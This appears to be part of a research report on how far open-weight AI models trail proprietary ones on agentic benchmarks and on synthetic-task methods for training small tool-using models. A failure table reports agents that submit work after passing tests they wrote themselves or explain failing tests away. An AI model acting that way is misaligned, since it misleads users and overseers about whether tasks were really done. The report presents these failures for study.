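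The best proprietary models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

### Lags in the length of tasks

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's time-horizon data and estimates that open-weight models lag proprietary ones by about 4.4 months. It also reports that proprietary models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

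The second figure follows from the first, so the two are one piece of evidence. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon of proprietary models doubles every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. For open-weight models, Mozilla estimates that it doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open-weight models would close the gap in about 11 months.

That projection rests on little data. METR added DeepSeek R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some Qwen models in June, gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking in November, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The log runs to May 2026 and lists no later open-weight model. Mozilla's fit, published in September 2026, therefore seems to rely mostly on open-weight models from 2025, and Mozilla calls the calculation a simplified reproduction. The fit's agreement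 with Epoch's general four-month average is mildly reassuring, but it is little evidence about K3 or GLM-5.3.

Open-weight models are also more work for METR to test. Its tasks are private, so METR has to find a host that runs the model correctly and reliably and keeps no record of the data. METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness that suits it, and runs it six times on each of the main tasks. METR's results come closer to the best each model can do than CAISI's, but CAISI uses the same harness for every model, which makes it easier to rule out the harness as the cause of a gap. The strongest proprietary models are also hard for METR to place, because it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

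### Newer models and their developers' claims

| Model | Developer's figures | Independent result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | level with GPT-5 (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding | below Opus 4.6 on PortBench (CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the cyber index (Epoch AI) |
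| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Artificial Analysis) |

SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports the claim for GLM-5.3 and adds that the model did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks. CyberGym is a single test of finding software flaws, so Z.ai's result can be correct even though GLM-5.3 is months behind on an index that combines many tests.

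Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models in cyber capability. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable of them on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

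Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence that open-weight models have nearly caught up. 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores in the table. They differ by less than one task out of 66, and the independent score is higher. It was the highest Artificial Analysis had recorded on that benchmark. Moonshot's own comparison lists Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. With so few tasks, the totals alone can't establish that K3.1 Pro is better than either model, but they make it unlikely that it is far behind on command-line work.

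On the Intelligence Index, which covers a wider range of tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 55 and ranks fourth of 215 models (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), above GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Artificial Analysis ran these tests before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the score applies to the model as Moonshot served it. Testing the downloaded weights would show whether other hosts can match that score.

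How far K3.1 Pro trails proprietary models on security benchmarks would be a misleading guide to its other abilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, so a low score would partly reflect that decision.

The independent evidence for Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, comes from a general index, not an agentic test. According to Raschka, Ergo's Progress Index score matches that of Claude Fable 5, from June.

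Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics, analysing data and drafting short research reports. Each model had its own workspace and one attempt per task, with no human help. Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, and that the proprietary models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even on those. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate a lag, and K3.1 Pro came out too late to be included.

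## Small open-weight models before extra training

Small open-weight models start much further behind proprietary ones than the large models in the previous section do. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran proprietary and open-weight models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 until October 2026, nearly always in Terminus 2. Claude Opus 5.5 led, solving 87.6% of the tasks. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on the list, solved 80.9%, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.4%. Opus 5.5's odds of solving a task were therefore about 1.7 times Kimi K3's and five times Qwen3.8-27B's.

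### Terminal-Bench scores by model size

The table gives scores for models as released, with proprietary models for comparison. The scores come from the list for version 2.1, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), and tests by Pi and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues.

| Version | Model | Pass rate in Terminus 2 | Tester and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | Pi and colleagues, February 2026 |
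| 2.0 | Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | the same |
| 2.0 | gpt-oss-20b | 3.1% | the same |
| 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | 3.4% | the same |
| 2.0 | GPT-5-Mini (proprietary) | 24.0% | the same |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.5 (proprietary) | 73.2% | Vals AI, June 2026 |
| 2.1 | Qwen3.5-4B | 17.6% | Shi and colleagues, August 2026 |
| 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 27.3% | the same |
| 2.1 | Qwen3.5-27B | 40.8% | the same |
| 2.1 | Qwen3.5-397B | 49.1% | the same |
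| 2.1 | Qwen3.6-27B | 53.9% | the same |
| 2.1 | Qwen3.8-27B | 58.4% | Vals AI, October 2026 |
| 2.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (proprietary) | 87.6% | the same |

Other testers report higher scores for proprietary models. The summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives Claude Mythos Preview 82% on that version, over five attempts per task. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* gives Fable 5.1 91.4%, compared with the 85.0% Vals AI measured.

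Qwen3-32B's score of 3.4% amounts to three of the 89 tasks. The model has four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, but their scores differ by less than one task. Pi and colleagues recorded no success for Qwen3-32B on 30 of the tasks, including all those in debugging, data science and model training. These scores are too close to zero to rank the small models against each other, but all of them are far below that of GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models.

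Size matters much more in the newer Qwen3.5 family. Going from 4 to 9 billion parameters adds 9.7 points, and going from 9 to 27 billion adds another 13.5. A fifteenfold increase from there, to 397 billion, adds only 8.2. But the largest model is a mixture of experts that uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token, while the 27B model uses all of its parameters, so the smaller last gain doesn't show that size stops mattering above 27 billion.

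Alibaba reports 73.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on version 2.1, according to DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B*. That is nearly 15 points above Vals AI's figure and would halve the gap to Opus 5.5. (Alibaba also measured 51.7% for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model from Meta.) A difference this large probably comes from the set-up. Vals AI's scores for proprietary models are close to those on the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard (80.5% and 80.4% for Fable 5, and 76.4% and 78.2% for GPT-5.5). But for the open-weight Kimi K2.6, Vals AI measured 53.6%, while Shi and colleagues measured 59.9%. Vals AI applies a time limit, so slow hosting may partly explain its lower scores for open-weight models. Qwen3.8-27B took 15 minutes per task on average, while Opus 5.5 took six.

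The small model also cost more to run, at $0.68 per task compared with $0.50 for Opus 5.5. It used 1.12 million tokens per task, while Opus 5.5 used 270,000.

### Conversations with tools

The table below compares models from one family, Qwen3, on customer service and function calling. In *Agentic Qwen*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the models, as released, on τ²-bench, with four attempts per task, and on the multi-turn conversations in BFCL version 4. The last column is the unweighted average across the four kinds of BFCL multi-turn conversation.

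| Model | τ² airline | τ² retail | τ² telecom | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 31.6% | 7.9% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32.0% | 55.3% | 31.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.5% | 44.7% | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 68.0% | 53.2% | 48.8% |

Lyu and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so the table shows only how far the small models trail a large open-weight one. Qwen3-8B scores nearly half as high as Qwen3-235B in retail but less than a sixth as high in telecom, where the customer also has tools. Parameter count is only a rough guide to performance. Qwen3-30B-A3B activates about 3 billion parameters at a time but scores higher in every τ² domain than Qwen3-32B, which activates all of its parameters.

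These scores may understate the models' abilities because Lyu and colleagues ran them with reasoning turned off. The models also date from April 2025, and newer small models would probably do better.

### Why small errors ruin long tasks

Small differences in reliability per step, which may have hurt V4 Pro on PortBench, also help explain why small models do better on single function calls than on long tasks. If a model gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p* and never repairs an error, it completes the task with probability

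$$P = p^n$$

| Success per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

The two models in this example both score very well on single calls, with a gap of only four points, but the gap grows to 46 points on 20-step tasks. A small model can therefore come close to a proprietary one on function calls and still be far behind on long tasks.

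The formula can also be used to calculate success per step from a benchmark score. If every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 took 20 steps, Qwen3-32B's score of 3.4% would correspond to 84% success per step, and GPT-5-Mini's 24.0% to 93%. That difference of nine percentage points per step would be enough for GPT-5-Mini to solve seven times as many tasks as Qwen3-32B.

The most important thing this leaves out is repair. An agent sees the result of each action and can often try again. If the model notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm, its effective success rate per step is

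$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

A model that gets 95% of steps right completes 36% of 20-step tasks if it repairs none of its errors and 60% if it repairs half. If it repairs four in five, it does as well as a model that gets 99% of steps right the first time. Training a model to recover from mistakes could therefore help as much as training it to avoid them.

The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard and that errors are independent, which can be far from true. Shi and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model, on about 6,000 practice tasks with an average of 23 checks each. It passed 89.4% of the individual checks but only 20.9% of the tasks, since a task counts only if every check passes. Checks aren't steps, but the same arithmetic applies to both, and if the failures had been independent, the model would have passed about 8% of the tasks. Failures cluster in some attempts, so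 multiplying probabilities underestimates the pass rate here. Still, 54% of the failed attempts missed only one or two checks.

Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. An early mistake can cause later ones, for instance when the model builds on a file it has broken. A weaker model may also need more steps for the same task, which gives it more chances to fail before time runs out.

### What goes wrong in failed attempts

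*Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed breakdown of failures on terminal tasks. Three of the researchers each read 20 failed attempts. They used what they found to write instructions for an AI agent, which then sorted all the failures.

| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Skipped part of the instructions, often after passing tests the agent wrote itself | 42.2% |
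| Relied on a few quick checks that missed harder cases | 29.5% |
| Stopped without checking anything | 12.9% |
| Kept calling modules or options that do not exist | 7.0% |
| Repeated nearly the same command ten or more times | 5.1% |
| Saw failing tests and explained them away | 3.3% |

In the first three groups, which make up 85% of the failures, the agent submitted its work without properly checking it against the instructions. Fan and colleagues do not say which model made these attempts, so the shares may not hold for small models. The near misses in Shi and colleagues' data suggest that large models have the same weakness.

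Evidence about small models is more scattered. Qwen3.8-27B's calls to a missing file reader, described earlier, belong in the fourth group. The BFCL results from Lyu and colleagues point to two more problems.

- Long inputs hurt some small models badly. With more text to search through, Qwen3-8B fell from 35.5% to 21.5% and Qwen3-32B from 50.5% to 33.0%, while Qwen3-235B lost only 4.5 points. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost just 1.5, so this isn't a fixed consequence of size.
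- Some models do not cope when a function they need is missing. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 47.0% to 14.0% in those conversations, although Qwen3-8B barely changed.

When the user leaves out a detail that the agent should ask for, every model does poorly, including Qwen3-235B at 35.0%.

Lyu and colleagues attribute part of their small models' remaining gap on web search to limited context, about 40,000 tokens. A longer context may not help much on terminal tasks. When Pi and colleagues raised the limit from about 41,000 tokens to 65,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained, its score fell from 13.0% to 11.9%, a difference within the noise.

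### How far behind is a model that fits on one graphics card?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 (then under $2,500), could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 scored on its release in December 2024.

Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open-weight models for particular benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be somewhat longer. Its comparison also relied mostly on question answering and on users' votes between chatbots, which can be poor guides to agentic performance. In Epoch's data, for example, Qwen3-32B scored 66.8% on GPQA-Diamond, level with GPT-4.1, a proprietary model released the same month. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, it solved fewer than half as many tasks as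 GPT-5-Nano, which solved 7.9%. Tuning may have contributed to this contrast, but the contrast would be large even without tuning, because GPQA-Diamond questions need no tools or long chain of actions.

Newer data give a lag similar to the 2025 estimate. In Epoch AI's 2026 index table, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, released on 25 February 2026, has an ECI of 144.9. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, has an ECI of 147.3. This gives a lag of about ten months, compared with an average of four months for the largest open-weight models. The 90% interval for the Qwen model's ECI runs from 141.0 to 151.4, so the lag could be as short as three months or longer than a year.

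Qwen3.8-27B, released between 10 August and 1 October 2026, gives a rough estimate of the lag on terminal tasks. The earliest proprietary model with a higher score on Vals AI's list is Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, so the lag is about six or seven months. However, the list leaves out many models from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.8% in Google's own harness, and the lag is nine or ten months if counted from that model's release in November 2025. Using Alibaba's own score of 73.0% would shorten the lag to four or five months.

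All of these figures may overstate how well a model performs on a gaming card. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes, but an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. The card's owner has to run a compressed copy, which may score lower than the copy a tester runs on a server.

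## Building practice tasks for conversations with tools

To train a small model to serve customers using tools, a developer needs thousands of recorded conversations in which an agent completed the task correctly. Such records are scarce, so research teams use models to invent the customers, the tasks and often the tools. Several teams have more than doubled the τ²-bench scores of an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

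### A refund task from start to finish

The methods differ in detail, but most go through the same five steps. Take an invented online shop that sells kitchen goods.

1. **Write the tools and a policy.** A model writes four tools, `find_orders`, `get_order`, `refund_to_card` and `give_store_credit`, and fills a small database with customers and orders. The policy allows refunds to the card for 30 days after delivery, and only store credit from day 31 to day 60.
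2. **Invent a user with a goal.** A customer wants her money back for a leaking kettle that cost $45 and arrived 34 days ago. Her instructions, which the agent never sees, are to mention only "a kettle" at first, to give her email address if asked, to claim that the kettle came about three weeks ago, and to accept store credit if the agent explains why. The only correct result is a credit of $45, with nothing refunded to the card.
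3. **Let a teacher act.** A strong model plays the agent and a user simulator plays the customer. In one attempt, the teacher asks for the email address, finds the order, reads the delivery date, explains the rule and gives the credit once she agrees. In another, it believes her about the three weeks and refunds the card. In a third, it mistypes the order number, gets an error, corrects the number and then gives the credit.
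4. **Check the result.** A program compares the database after each attempt with the correct one. The first and third attempts match it.
5. **Keep or discard.** The developer trains the student on the two successful attempts and throws the other away.

The third attempt is worth keeping because it shows the student how to recover from an error. Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) keep such attempts for this reason in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*.

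### Starting from the answer

If a model writes the customer's request first, the available tools may be unable to fulfill it. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) run the tools first. Their software picks a chain of compatible tools and runs it, and a model writes a request only if the chain worked. For the refund task, the software would look up the order and give the credit, and the model would then write a customer request that those steps fulfill.

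AgentScaler, a method from Fang and colleagues at Alibaba, does something similar on a larger scale. The team collected more than 30,000 tools and linked those whose parameters have similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then split them into more than 1,000 domains. For each domain, the team generated a database and turned every tool into a short Python program that reads or writes to the database. To make a task, software follows the links from tool to tool, fills in the arguments and runs each call. The final state of the database is the correct answer, and the customer's goal is written to match.

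Comparing databases can't catch mistakes in tasks that only look things up, because those tasks never change the database. For these tasks, Fang and colleagues keep an attempt only if it makes exactly the expected calls with the expected arguments. This strict rule also discards attempts that found the right answer through different calls.

A walk through a network of tools can also produce tasks that no customer would ask for. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, start instead from ordinary web text, such as an explanation of how to claim back a hospital bill. Roughly 14% of the 250,000 or so passages they sampled describe a procedure with several steps. Their method, GEM, has a model extract the steps and design tools for them. The open-weight model GLM-4.6 then writes a whole conversation, including the tools' replies, and a further pass makes it harder. One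 passage about photo editing yielded the rule that text must be between 8 and 96 points. In the resulting conversation, the customer asks for text larger than 96 points, and the agent has to refuse and suggest an alternative.

Training on 10,000 of these trajectories raised Qwen3-32B from 28.4% to 44.9% on the multi-turn conversations in BFCL version 3, and Qwen3-8B from 18.0% to 30.3%. Most of the larger model's gain came from making the conversations harder, since it reached only 32.5% without that step.

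### Code or a model behind the tools

AgentScaler's tools are working programs, but Simia, a method by Li, Inan and colleagues, doesn't require writing any. GPT-5 or o4-mini writes a complete conversation in one go, including the tools' outputs. The prompt contains the tool descriptions, the policy and one example conversation. If the agent in the new conversation looks up an order, the model makes up plausible order details. The team started with about 5,000 examples from airline and retail customer service, the same two domains it tested on, and produced 90,000 conversations.

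Without a database, there is no final state to check. Simia's automatic checks cover only form, such as whether each call names a real tool and has readable arguments. A conversation in which the agent wrongly refunds the kettle to the card could pass these checks and end up in the training data.

The student models still improved a great deal. Averaged across τ²-bench's airline and retail domains, Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 36.9% to 58.9% and Qwen3-8B's from 23.8% to 49.3%. Li, Inan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on equal amounts of data from real and imitated environments. The imitated data worked better on τ²-bench and about as well on two other benchmarks. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the environment, because GPT-4 produced some of the data from real environments, while newer models wrote the imitations. The clearer advantage of imitation is that it can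 supply more data. Qwen3-8B reached only 35.7% when trained on the original 5,000 examples.

Imitated tools can contradict themselves, which matters most in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts the same task many times. Suppose `get_order` gives a delivery date 34 days ago in one attempt and 12 days ago in the next. Refunding the card is wrong in the first attempt and right in the second, so training both discourages and encourages the refund. To prevent this, *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of earlier calls and replies for each task. When the student makes an equivalent call, the model that imitates the tools repeats the earlier reply. The lists average about 30 entries, short enough to fit in that model's prompt.

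Training in an imitated environment can even work better than training in the real one. Li, Inan and colleagues used reinforcement learning in both kinds of environment on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work. The student solved 64.7% of tasks that span two applications after training in the imitation, and 60.8% after training in the real environment. For tasks with three applications, the figures were 34.5% and 28.6%. The real environment returned a fixed failure message, while the imitation's messages explained the problem, for example that a meeting overlapped with lunch.

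### Facts the agent has to ask for

The customer with the kettle reveals her email address only if the agent asks. SynthAgent, the method in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, builds every task around missing information like this. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, starts from a short description of a person and works out how that person would get some job done. It designs about four tools for the job and forbids one action. It then makes the detailed request vague and moves the facts it removed to the simulated user's private notes.

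In one of the team's tasks, a user asks the agent for a weekly newsletter for an elderly resident. Only the user knows that the newsletter should include a photo and end with a question for the family. The agent must confirm that a voice message lasts no more than 90 seconds before transcribing it.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 15,096 such tasks, plus about 4,000 mathematics and search problems. They also tested the effect of removing parts of the data.

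| Training data | τ² airline | τ² retail | τ² telecom | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 15.0% | 32.5% | 8.8% | 28.1% |
| Mathematics and search only | 22.0% | 38.2% | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| With tool tasks, nothing hidden | 22.0% | 35.3% | 28.9% | 39.1% |
| With tool tasks, facts hidden | 34.5% | 57.2% | 38.2% | 42.6% |

When the tool tasks hid no facts, they added almost nothing to what the student gained from mathematics and search. Hiding facts added 22 points in retail but only 3.5 on BFCL, where just one of the four kinds of conversation leaves out a detail the agent should ask for.

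Lyu and colleagues explain this by how reinforcement learning works. In their algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the student makes a group of attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, the training signal for attempt *i*, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar{R}$ is the group's average. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative one less likely. If the request spells out every step, nearly all attempts follow it and earn the same reward, so every advantage is close to zero and the student learns little. Suppose a student passes a task 98% of the time and makes 16 attempts. In 72% of such groups, all 16 succeed and the task teaches nothing. If it passes half the time, almost every group contains both successes and failures.

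Another, simpler explanation is that practice with hidden facts is closer to the test, because τ²-bench's customers also hold facts back. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Partial credit makes attempts easier to tell apart. SynthAgent's reward is

$$R = I \cdot \frac{S + Q}{2}$$

where *S* is the share of subgoals that the student reached, *Q* is the share of required questions that it asked, and *I* is 0 if it did anything forbidden and 1 otherwise. If an agent completes three of four subgoals in the refund task and asks one of two required questions, it earns (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625. If it also makes a forbidden card refund, it earns nothing.

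### Repairing examples instead of discarding them

Discarding every failed example leaves data that are too easy, because the hardest examples fail most often. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ToolLoop* on single-turn requests, some of which need several function calls at once. Their software returns errors to the model that writes the examples, which can try again up to three times. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three versions of the data. On BFCL's single-turn tasks, the Qwen3 model scored 82.1% as released, 80.0% after training on unchecked examples, 82.6% when the team discarded the failures, and 86.4% when the example-writing model repaired them.

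Whole conversations are much harder to repair than single-turn examples. *Close the Loop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes InfTool, a method in which models play the user, the agent and the server that runs the tools. The models corrected 88% of the hallucinations in single-turn examples but only 12% of those in conversations, and the team had to throw out many of the rest. Without this self-correction, the student model learned to call a tool every time, and its score for recognising that no tool fits a request fell from 88.9% to 4.9%.

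### Five methods with the same student

Five of these studies use Qwen3-8B, so it is the best basis for comparing them. The table gives τ²-bench scores before and after training. The last row is AgenticQwen, a later method whose lead authors also led SynthAgent.

| Method | Training data | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler, September 2025 | amount not given | 30.5% to 44.0% | 41.2% to 58.8% | 23.5% to 45.4% |
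| Simia, November 2025 | 90,000 trajectories | 16.0% to 46.7% | 31.6% to 51.9% | not tested |
| SynthAgent, January 2026 | 15,096 tool tasks, about 4,000 other problems | 15.0% to 34.5% | 32.5% to 57.2% | 8.8% to 38.2% |
| GEM, January 2026 | 10,000 trajectories | 13.0% to 22.0% | 38.2% to 44.5% | not tested |
| AgenticQwen, April 2026 | about 100,000 examples | 14.5% to 40.5% | 31.6% to 60.3% | 7.9% to 53.5% |

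The untrained model's airline score ranges from 13.0% to 30.5% across papers, so the gains are more comparable than the final scores. Differences in set-up must explain much of that range. For instance, SynthAgent and AgenticQwen turned the model's reasoning off.

GEM's gains are the smallest, but it used the fewest trajectories and none of them came from τ-bench's own domains. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 of Simia's trajectories and tested it in their own set-up. The airline score rose from 13.0% to 35.5%, a large gain like the one Simia reported. The retail score rose only 5 points, from 38.2% to 43.2%, while Simia reported a gain of 20. The smaller sample may account for some of the difference, but the retail gain clearly depends on the set-up.

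Xu and colleagues left Simia's data out of their BFCL comparison because models trained on it generally scored low. They suggest the scores were low because all of the data come from τ-bench's domains. If so, the models learned more about handling airline and retail customer service than about using tools in general.

### What reinforcement learning adds after imitation

SynthAgent and AgenticQwen use reinforcement learning without first training the model by imitation (supervised fine-tuning). SynthAgent skips imitation because the released Qwen3 models already write tool calls in the right format. Three other teams used imitation first and then reinforcement learning, so their results show what the second stage adds.

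| Method and student | Benchmark | Start | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simia, Qwen3-8B | τ², airline and retail | 23.8% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Simia, Qwen2.5-7B | OfficeBench | 19.2% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| InfTool, Qwen2.5-32B | BFCL version 3 | 19.8% | 65.3% | 70.9% |
| Toloka, Qwen3.5-4B | Toloka's own tasks | 6.2% | 49.7% | 70.8% |

Imitation brought a larger gain than reinforcement learning in every row. It trains the student on examples of good conversations, but these cover only the situations the teacher encountered. In reinforcement learning, the student encounters problems it caused itself and learns which responses to them work.

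The largest second-stage gain, 21 points, comes from Toloka's *Teaching a 4B agent enterprise tool use*. Toloka licenses the data it used and sells the training as a service, so it has an interest in a good result. Toloka built eleven simulated businesses with about 1,900 tasks and collected roughly 4,000 successful trajectories from several leading models. The 4B model first learned to imitate these trajectories, then practised in live copies of the environments, where it received rewards only for completed tasks.

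Toloka kept one business, an airline's cargo desk, out of both training stages. The student solved 11.2% of that desk's tasks after imitation and 43.5% after reinforcement learning, so some of what it learned from the other ten businesses carried over. The gains on public benchmarks were much smaller. The model went from 56.6% as released to 59.4% on τ³-bench, a difference that could be due to chance on 375 tasks, and from 55.9% to 62.6% on BFCL version 4. It got worse at τ³-bench's telecom tasks because it tried to use tools that belong to the customer. The rise from 6% to 71% therefore mostly measures skill at Toloka's kind of task.

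InfTool's result raises the question of whether more imitation would have done as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that imitation alone, with 50,000 examples, came close to the score after reinforcement learning but needed about twice as much data. When the SynthAgent team compared the two methods using equal amounts of data, imitating Qwen3-235B gave much smaller gains than reinforcement learning. Both results are consistent with the view that models improve more per task with reinforcement learning, but neither shows that it reaches a level that imitation never could.

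Reinforcement learning stalls when the tasks become too easy, so AgenticQwen, which Lyu and colleagues developed for Alibaba, makes them harder after every round. Qwen3-235B analyzes the attempts of the model being trained and adds branches to the tasks. If a task was to book a flight, for example, the flight may now be sold out, and the agent has to look for a train. Qwen3-235B then writes a new task in which that branch is the right one. It also invents customers who mislead the agent. In one task, a coach nominates a player for a state team and claims that the school has confirmed his eligibility, but the school's records show that his grades are too low. The agent has to check the records and refuse the nomination, while still making a harmless change to the player's profile that the coach also requests.

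Qwen3-8B's average score over the three τ² domains and four kinds of BFCL conversation rose from 23.8% to 47.4%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's rose from 36.2% to 50.2%. Qwen3-235B scored 52.0%. Lyu and colleagues stopped after three rounds of harder tasks because the two smaller models were approaching that score and the team expected diminishing returns. A ceiling there would not be surprising, since Qwen3-235B wrote the tasks, simulated the users and tools, and judged the attempts, and the team kept a new task only if a strong model could solve it. Training like this can bring a small open-weight model close to a large one, but passing a proprietary model well ahead of both would probably take a stronger teacher.

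### Parity with which proprietary model?

Five of the teams compared their students with proprietary models, and each found at least one that its best student beat.

| Method and student | Benchmark | Before | After | A proprietary model it beat | Best proprietary model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler, Qwen3-30B-A3B | τ², three domains | 47.7% | 61.8% | Claude Sonnet 4, 56.3% | GPT-5, 80.1% |
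| Simia, Qwen2.5-32B | τ², airline and retail | 36.9% | 58.9% | GPT-4o, 54.2% | GPT-5, 67.6% |
| InfTool, Qwen2.5-32B | BFCL version 3 | 19.8% | 70.9% | GPT-5.2, 60.4% | Claude Opus 4.5, 78.9% |
| GEM, Qwen3-32B | BFCL version 3, multi-turn | 28.4% | 44.9% | GPT-4.1, 38.9% | GPT-4.1, 38.9% |
| ToolLoop, Qwen3-4B | BFCL version 4, single-turn | 82.1% | 86.4% | Claude Opus 4.5, 84.2% | Claude Opus 4.5, 84.2% |

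Simia's student matched GPT-4o in November 2025, about 18 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The lag on that benchmark may be shorter, because the student is also level with GPT-4.1 (59.1%), which came out in April 2025, seven months before the student matched it. The benchmark's 164 tasks are too few to show which figure is right, since the standard error of the difference between two models is about five points when only the totals are known. GPT-5, which was already three months old in November 2025, scored nearly nine points higher than the student.

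The student was also less consistent than its average suggests. It solved 61.7% of retail tasks on a single attempt but only 38.6% on three attempts in a row. The open-weight xLAM-2-70B had a similar single-attempt score (63.2%) but solved 46.5% of the tasks three times in a row.

AgentScaler's comparison is more up to date. Its largest student was about level with Claude Sonnet 4, which was four months old when the paper came out. The oldest proprietary model in the comparison that beat the student was o3, from April 2025, which suggests a lag of at least five months. GPT-5, released a month before the paper, was 18 points ahead of the student. Most of that lead came from telecom, where GPT-5 scored 96.7% and the student scored 55.3%.

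InfTool's headline gain, from 19.8% to 70.9%, seems to be measured from the version of Qwen2.5-32B that Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version, which most people would download, scores 62.2% in the same study, so InfTool's gain over it is 8.7 points. That is still an improvement over Alibaba's own training, and the lead is much larger on τ²-bench (67.0% to 40.0% in retail and 67.5% to 21.0% in telecom).

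Beating GPT-5.2 on BFCL means little, since the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-32B already did so without InfTool. Some of the proprietary scores also look like artefacts. OpenAI's o3 scores zero in all four categories that require several calls at once, but 87.0% when it must pick one function from several. The zeros more likely come from the format the benchmark expects, or a limit in OpenAI's service, than from a lack of ability.

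GEM's comparison leaves out the models that do best on its benchmark. GPT-4.1 was nine months old when Xu and colleagues published. Li, Zhang and colleagues list an average of 68.4% across the same four kinds of conversation for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is more than 23 points above GEM's best student.

ToolLoop's student model beats Opus 4.5, but on a test that barely distinguishes between the models. The student was only two points behind Opus 4.5 before any extra training, and Qwen3-32B already scored higher than Opus 4.5 as released. Opus 4.5 was also ten months old when Zeng and colleagues published.

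SynthAgent and AgenticQwen were tested only against open-weight models, and even those comparisons depend on the run. Qwen3-235B scores 37.7% on τ² telecom in the SynthAgent study and 53.2% in the AgenticQwen study, although its other six scores are the same in both. SynthAgent's 14-billion-parameter student scores 44.7%, which is above the first figure but well below the second.

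## Collecting and selecting trajectories for command-line and coding tasks

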